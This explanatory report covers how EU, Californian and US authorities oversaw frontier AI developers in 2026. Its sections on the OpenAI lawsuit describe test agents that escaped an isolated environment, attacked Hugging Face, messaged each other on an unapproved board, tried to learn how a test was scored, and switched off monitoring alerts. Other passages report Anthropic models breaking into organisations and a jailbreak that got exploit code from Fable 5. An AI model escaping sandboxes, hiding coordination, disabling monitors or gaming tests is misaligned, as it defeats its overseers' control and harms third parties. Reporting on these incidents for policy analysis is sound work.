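METR and the other evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI with the companies' permission. Since 2 August 2026, the European AI Office, a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had legal power to demand documents from AI companies and test their models whether or not the companies agree. The Commission can then fine the companies or restrict their sales in Europe.

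### Duties of model providers

Under the AI Act, a provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. Since August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many tasks, has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. It must also give certain information to the authorities and to companies that build products on the model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

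The Act places further duties on providers of models with systemic risk, which it presumes when training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The harms include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control.

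These duties are broad, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in much of the detail. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required.

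The Act still applies to Meta, which refused to sign the code, so Meta has to show compliance in some other way. Companies that sign get easier treatment. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Commission has said it will focus on checking that they follow the code and will give them "increased trust". That is a sensible reward for accepting detailed commitments, provided the Office checks whether companies keep them.

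### From questions to fines

The Office starts with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff talk with a provider about its safety practices. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls them the "first tool of choice". If these talks aren't enough, the Office can use its formal powers.

| Step | What it allows |
|---|---|
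| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Obtain access to the model and test it |
| Corrective order (Article 93) | Require the provider to comply or to reduce a systemic risk |
| Market restriction (Article 93) | Restrict sales of the model in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

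The Commission can fine a company without going through every step. Ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation is enough, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. But before imposing any fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow a reply.

Mondaq also describes a power to inspect a company's premises and interview people, but this applies to certain AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model. ChatGPT seems to be one. For the underlying models, the Office relies on requests and evaluations, so it has less access than a bank examiner stationed inside a bank. According to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026), Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers.

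The percentage sets the maximum fine for any company with turnover above €500 million, but 3 percent may not be enough to deter a frontier developer. The invented company in the traffic comparison earned $2 billion a month, gained $200 million by skipping a safety test and had a 1 in 4 chance of punishment. Its maximum fine would be $720 million. Even if the Commission always imposed the maximum, the company's expected penalty would be $180 million, slightly less than its gain.

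Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools. But he told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider can get around it by saying that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down one model and is using another.

### Four months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, is more likely to have seen the letters. One set of questions covered model security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks.

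OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' attacks on outside organisations before announcing them publicly, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies also handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in an interview with the news agency dpa that both companies had received requests, *KI-Angriffe* reports. Several Chinese firms had also received them.

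In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to a report that Uuk summarises, it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

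In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. At that point the Commission had not announced any formal finding or fine against any provider under these rules.

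### Models that have not reached the market

Both companies' incidents happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, based on concepts such as placing a product on the market. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do not apply to research, testing or development.

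The Commission rejects this, saying the duties on models with systemic risk apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier added that the Office can act from the testing phase onward if a provider's loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

LawAI describes a position between the two, in which a company that intends to sell a model in Europe must comply from the start of development, but the Office cannot enforce the duties until the model launches. The Office could then do little to stop a dangerous training run, and a model meant only for internal use might not be covered at all.

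The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Its drafters wrote the definition for finished AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added rules for models. "Property" appears to mean physical objects, so many cyberattacks would fall outside the definition.

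The Commission's guidelines extend the definition to serious cybersecurity breaches, and the Code of Practice contains a similar rule. LawAI finds this reading persuasive because the Office can't assess risks it never hears about, but the guidelines don't bind the courts. The Act also doesn't excuse providers merely because a model contributed indirectly. If a released model and an internal one both contributed to an attack, a useful report would have to cover both.

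The planned cases may avoid part of this problem. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The question would then be whether the companies had taken proper precautions, rather than whether each attack met the definition of a serious incident. If the courts accept that argument, the Act will cover more of AI development than its wording suggests.

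### Scarce staff

A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Other counts of the people who oversee advanced models are similar. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* repeats Politico's figure of 37. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI said about 35 people worked on enforcement.

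The counts of 36 to 38 almost certainly describe the same safety unit at slightly different times. Touzet's 35 could be a rounded figure for that unit or for the compliance team. The two teams together have 72 people, but the compliance team also handles other parts of the Act. The New Indian Express put the whole Office at around 125 in October, and nobody has explained the difference from 145.

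Another figure of 38 has added to the confusion. AP reported in July that the Office was expanding by 38 people, but Soares describes these as posts the Commission had proposed, which still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

The claim that the work needs over 150 people comes from a Swedish article, Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The article gives this number beside Touzet's estimate of current staff but doesn't explain how anyone arrived at the figure of 150. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), eight think tanks asked for a similar number, 160 by 2030, in an open letter. The figure is therefore best read as a request from groups that want stronger enforcement.

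A rough calculation suggests that the request isn't excessive. About 30 public models had passed the European compute threshold by April 2025, so 38 officials would have had roughly one model each. With the 165 models forecast for the end of 2028, each official would have more than four, while a staff of 160 would have about one each. These ratios overstate the workload because several models often come from the same company and old ones need less attention, but the number of models will probably grow much faster than the staff.

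Hiring has been slow, partly because EU salaries can't match the industry's. The safety unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. Its current head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience as an EU official, but no direct background in AI safety. The Office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and has appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as its lead scientific adviser. It has also invited contractors to bid for technical work, including tests of AI agents.

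With so few people, the Office has to choose its cases. Touzet would concentrate on the small number of companies with the most capable models, which makes sense because their failures could do the most damage. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in Dagens PS against devoting all the Office's resources to cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks make headlines. If the Office waits for public incidents, it will neglect dangers that haven't yet caused one.

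Ordinary people can do little to correct the Office's choices. Its public complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Only companies that build on a model can formally complain about its provider. Employees and contractors can also report violations anonymously, which may matter more, since they know what happens before a release.

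### Reliance on providers' declarations

The Office learns most of what it knows from the companies it oversees. Three European groups, with researchers including Stuart Russell, argue in the open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They say the EU should be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

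Martino Lena thinks access alone won't solve this. A developer decides what "safe" means for its model, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Two companies that make very different choices can both report that a model passed. She proposes a public classification of these choices. Companies could still make their own choices but would have to disclose them. This would make reports easier to compare, although the Office would still need its own experts to judge whether a choice was reasonable.

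A regulator that depends on disclosure can also end up pursuing the companies that disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic face questions about incidents they reported. But the Commission later acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to report a May 2026 incident involving the software registry RubyGems. A company may avoid questions if it conceals an incident or monitors its models too poorly to notice one.

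LawAI suggests protecting companies that disclose problems, as aviation regulators protect people who report safety problems. The Office could promise to treat full reporting as a sign of good faith and to favour monitoring over sanctions. That would encourage disclosure, but a company could use it to escape punishment for serious negligence. The protection would work best if companies that concealed problems faced much heavier penalties and had a fair chance of being caught.

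### American pressure

In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, the Digital Markets Act. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Most leading AI developers are American, so strict enforcement of the AI Act could provoke the same reaction. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that Washington might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests.

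An unnamed EU official admitted to The New Indian Express that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on American technology. The Commission also negotiates trade agreements for the EU, so the institution that decides on fines also has to deal with any retaliation. Benifei wants the Commission to guarantee the AI Office's operational independence.

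One anonymous remark is weak evidence that pressure has changed any decision. The Google fine shows that the Commission will sometimes punish an American company despite threats, and the Commission's planned proceedings would target two more. The danger is that developers will come to rely on Washington's protection, as diplomats in New York relied on their immunity.

The US government can also obstruct the Office without making threats. US export control orders delayed the EU's testing of Anthropic's Mythos model by months, and an EU official said this could happen again. European law can require a company to give evaluators access to its model, but the company may be unable to comply if its own government forbids it.

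### The record of data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also allowed large fines, but few were imposed early on. It took effect in May 2018, with a maximum fine of 4 percent of worldwide turnover. France fined Google €50 million eight months later. But Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, handled many of the largest cases and was slow to finish them. It first fined a large technology company in December 2020, when it ordered Twitter to pay €450,000. It fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023, five years after the law took effect.

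Four months without a fine is therefore weak evidence of how strict the AI Office will eventually be. The Office also has an advantage over the GDPR system, because it oversees model providers centrally and doesn't have to wait for the country where a company has its headquarters to act. But central oversight also gives the companies and the American government a single institution to pressure.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year, as they did under the GDPR. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine. Early orders would also be more useful than a fine five years later, when the model would be obsolete.

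### Gradual enforcement or full powers now

The Commission argues that dialogue clarifies what the rules require and helps companies improve their practices. It says it applied the Act in stages so that it could learn from the first rules before enforcing the rest. Regnier says the rules are already working because they have made companies give information to regulators, though he declined to give details. The uncertainty about testing is another reason for the Office to be careful, since losing its first big case in court could weaken it for years.

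Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years". Before it began, she and other campaigners wrote to the Commission, arguing that the system would not be credible unless the Commission used penalties where appropriate. The later letter to EU leaders called for the Commission to follow its information requests with its full range of powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Benifei also wants the Office to act immediately, but says it needs more resources and expertise to do so.

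Waiting is easier to justify for fines than for evaluations. To impose a fine, the Commission must prove a breach of rules that courts have not yet interpreted. Evaluating a model already on sale in Europe raises fewer legal doubts and would give the Office evidence that didn't come from the company. An evaluation mainly requires expert time, which the Office lacks, and access to the model, which the US government may delay.

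Corrective orders could also come before fines. Pandit suggests that regulators say in advance what they might require after an incident, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed the problem. Companies would then know what to expect, and the Office could act without first deciding how large a fine a company deserved. If each unsatisfactory answer leads only to another round of questions, the Office could act too late, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did.

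## California's frontier AI law and its lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, while the European Commission was still sending the company questions. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, but California sued under older and much more general laws.

### What SB 53 requires

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety and testing duties on developers of large models. He set up a working group to study the subject instead, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, requires companies to write down how they handle catastrophic risk, publish that account and follow it, but it sets no safety standard that a model must meet.

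The law applies once a developer begins training a model above the 10^26 threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue count as "large" and have extra duties.

| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | Publish basic facts about a new model by its release; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part |
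| Incident report | All frontier developers | Tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers | Don't punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law; large developers also need an anonymous internal channel |

The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or report, for making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or for not following its own framework. Only the Attorney General can bring the case. The duty to follow the framework has the most potential because it makes a company's promises legally binding, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise less.

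The law's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed AI agents leaving a test environment might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects workers who report violations of the law but may not protect those who report a danger that breaks no law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI approves of starting with transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat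 violations. It also creates an AI office inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers.

### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains SB 53's "trust but verify" approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence. Public bodies should then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules.

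California's approach still relies more on trusting AI developers than on verifying their claims. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, but unlike the European AI Office, it has no power under SB 53 to test models. The law also doesn't require outside audits, which Illinois does. Singer and colleagues think the state needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow very quickly.

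The law's strength will depend partly on decisions officials make in its first years, such as how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports to examine first. California needs experts to make these decisions, and it is competing with the companies it oversees to hire them. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic and Dean Ball at OpenAI. In late 2025 the Attorney General's office also announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block.

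### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 and a more capable, unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. The models ran as agents, which pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. For such tests, OpenAI removes some safeguards that its public models have, and it relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents off the internet.

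The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

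METR published its outside investigation on 26 August. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This explanation is less certain than the message count because METR inferred it from what the agents wrote and delegated much of the reading to other AI agents.

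After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents had been breaking out for months before the attack. OpenAI promised stronger safeguards, but in October it disclosed that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and even switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

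### The state's allegations

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena in October, according to a California Department of Justice press release. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. No court has ruled on any of his allegations.

According to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. He says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. Meanwhile, the company was assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight.

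According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state also alleges in its suit that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026 and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. The state can't easily tell, because it says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

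OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. He said that since July it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened safeguards across its research systems.

### Unfair competition and public nuisance

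Bonta brings two claims, one of them under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. To prove deception, the state's lawyers can compare OpenAI's public assurances with its internal records. They don't have to show that a model was likely to cause a catastrophe, or that any particular customer lost money. OpenAI could reply that its assurances were too general to mislead anyone, or that it believed them at the time.

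The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a community or a considerable number of people. A factory that fills a town with smoke is a typical example. In the state's view, whatever society gains from unsafe tests is worth less than the damage they could do to companies, public bodies and people online. The state warns of attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks, according to NPR.

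The nuisance claim seems harder to prove. The known damage fell on particular organisations, which could sue for themselves, while the danger to the wider public is mostly in the future. OpenAI can also say that testing a model's ability to attack computers helps people defend against such attacks. Bonta would presumably answer that he objects to the poor containment, not the testing. He compared AI with cars and toys, which companies may not build or test without proper safeguards if those products can hurt people. If a court accepts the claim, it will have found that existing law covers AI development even before a model reaches any customer.

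The state says the attack was entirely foreseeable, and both claims are stronger if it can prove this. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. Those warnings show that OpenAI knew of the general danger, but evidence that staff knew this test environment was leaking would be much more damaging.

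### Why there is no claim under SB 53

Neither of these claims is brought under SB 53, although Bonta is the only official who can enforce it. This is probably because the law didn't cover the attack. Constantin, citing Politico, writes that the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, so OpenAI revealed the attack without being required to under SB 53.

The wording of the statute makes this plausible. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody reported an injury at Hugging Face. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If a model deceives its developer, that can count without an injury if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.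 The state could have argued that the agents' secret messages met this definition, but it would then have had to prove how the messages affected the risk of catastrophe, which is much harder than proving that the agents broke into a company.

Bonta might also have claimed that OpenAI broke its own published framework. This would have been difficult if the framework was loosely worded or did not promise what OpenAI failed to do. SB 53 could still matter in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice.

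In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed before the law passed. It was the first major developer to ask for changes. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and protect against models getting around internal security controls. But an incident would count only if a model could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face but apparently not agents taking over OpenAI's own systems, which may be more dangerous if the agents can use those systems to hide what they do next.

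### What a court could order

The state asks for civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court treated 80 losses of control as one violation each and held both OpenAI entities liable, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

The hypothetical developer in the traffic comparison, with revenue of $2 billion a month, would earn this much in about nine minutes. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is 400 times as high, but 80 violations would still bring at most $80 million in penalties.

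The total could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements instead of incidents. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had set only $1,250 per violation but found more than 200,000 violations. A statement OpenAI made to millions of users could in theory produce even more violations, although judges must also consider how serious the conduct was and what the defendant can afford.

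Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and return any money or property it gained that way. Those profits would be hard to calculate, because a risky test and a great deal of lawful work both contribute to a model that earns money later.

An injunction would probably matter more than money. According to Engadget, the state wants the court to make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. If OpenAI disobeyed the order, a judge could punish it without deciding again whether unsafe testing is a nuisance. But to write a useful order, the judge would need to know what adequate monitoring looks like, and OpenAI's October disclosure suggests that the company hasn't solved this problem.

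The case may also take too long to affect today's models. Californian counties and cities sued makers of lead paint for public nuisance in 2000, and the case ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. The money could still help because the paint was still on the walls. If the case against OpenAI also took 19 years, an order about test environments built in 2026 would be useless long before it was issued. Bonta could ask for a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continued, but he would have to persuade a judge early on that he was likely to win. Congress could also weaken California's position by overriding state AI laws, as federal officials have tried to do.

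### Was OpenAI singled out?

Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. This would probably fail as a legal defence, since OpenAI would have to show that California chose it for a reason the Constitution forbids. Whether the state had good grounds for starting with OpenAI is still a fair question, because its rivals have had incidents too.

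Anthropic's incidents look similar in kind. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and that malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. It disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) adds two examples from press reports, in which an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and another got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. OpenAI's attack involved far more agents, and OpenAI's models also entered an Australian government health database. According to NPR, Meta has said, without giving details of the harm, that its systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

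OpenAI and Anthropic differ most clearly in what they knew. OpenAI has admitted that it neglected monitoring that its researchers thought important, and the state says it missed warning signs for weeks. Anthropic attributes its breaches to errors in how it set up the tests. If that is right, Anthropic was careless but did not necessarily carry on after a warning. But this is Anthropic's own explanation, and a subpoena might uncover evidence of greater fault.

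Anthropic doesn't appear to have been better than OpenAI at detection. OpenAI took about a week to connect its agents with the attack and needed the victim's help. The tests in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations dated back to April. The company disclosed the breaches only on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, so some may have gone unnoticed for three months.

Both companies disclosed incidents that no American law required them to reveal. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack within a day of identifying it, but it has been less open since. According to NPR, it reported 80 losses of control to Bonta's office, more than it has disclosed to the public. If the state is right that OpenAI withheld the details and discouraged employees from speaking about safety, the state would have another reason to sue it first.

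Pusateri's statement about "every major AI lab" is well supported for Anthropic and Meta, and less so for Google. Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups named Google as a defendant in their own suit, along with Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, but the four incidents in the opening paragraph of their complaint all involve OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

Bonta also had a particular reason to watch OpenAI. In 2025 he helped clear the company's restructuring and signed a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that in September he said his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic. A coalition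 of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, wrote to OpenAI that it may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

On the public evidence, then, California had reasonable grounds to sue OpenAI first, but that evidence is lopsided. The public knows about OpenAI's 80 incidents because the state asked for them, and nobody has published a comparable count for Anthropic, Meta or Google. Traffic researchers had the same problem with tickets, which record only the drivers police stopped. If Bonta never demands similar records from the other companies, OpenAI's complaint will become more convincing, and developers will learn that recording and disclosing incidents is riskier than not counting them.

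The private suit avoids this problem by naming five companies as defendants. Four advocacy groups filed it four days before Bonta filed his, in the same court and under the same Unfair Competition Law. But private plaintiffs, unlike the Attorney General, must show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they complain of, and the groups may find that hard to do.

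## Voluntary commitments and case-by-case orders in Washington

Congress has never passed a general safety law for frontier developers. The federal government has relied instead on executive orders, voluntary agreements and commands to individual companies. President Trump has tried to stop the states from passing such laws of their own.

### Two executive orders and an accord

In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override many state AI laws, though not those on child safety.

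A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, though Congress can override a state law and a court can strike one down for conflicting with federal law or the Constitution. SB 53 therefore took effect on schedule in January. The White House later asked Congress for a national framework that would displace much of the states' legislation, according to Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026), but Congress has not enacted one.

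On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on testing new AI models. It required agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release, according to S&P Global (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. A consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* attributed the delay in signing the order to objections from industry, including former White House adviser David Sacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final version, according to Fortune (2026).

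On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reports that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Courts enforce statutes, contracts and their own orders, and the accord is none of these. If a signatory dismissed its auditor, no official could fine it for doing so.

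### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government can still act forcefully against a single company. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few organisations that defend computer systems, and three days later it had to switch off both. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.

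Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

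Lutnick relied on a regulation and a statute. The regulation, 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets the Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The statute, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 USC 4817(b)(1)), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

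Lawyers doubt that either provision stretches this far. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to a Canadian as much as to a Russian. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. A larger difficulty is that Anthropic may not be exporting anything when it answers a question from abroad, because the user receives text, not the weights or the code. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the bureau had treated remote use of software as something other than an export in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none.

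The government could reply that a foreign developer might copy much of a model's ability by distilling it from enough answers. Harvard Law Review argues that this reply is unconvincing because a similar problem already arises under export rules for ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as exporting the code.

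Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government withdrew the order a week later, so a court probably no longer needed to rule on it. If so, the bureau could make the same claim again without a court having decided whether it is legal.

### What evidence the government had

Anthropic said it received only verbal evidence at first. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards, a practice known as jailbreaking. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

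Anthropic then tested other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same exploit code. The company also says that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem, so its account needs independent confirmation.

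The government may have had a better case than the Amazon report suggests. Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An official could reasonably worry that a small flaw in the safeguards would lead to a bigger one. But that worry is about future jailbreaks, and Anthropic says nobody had found one that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities.

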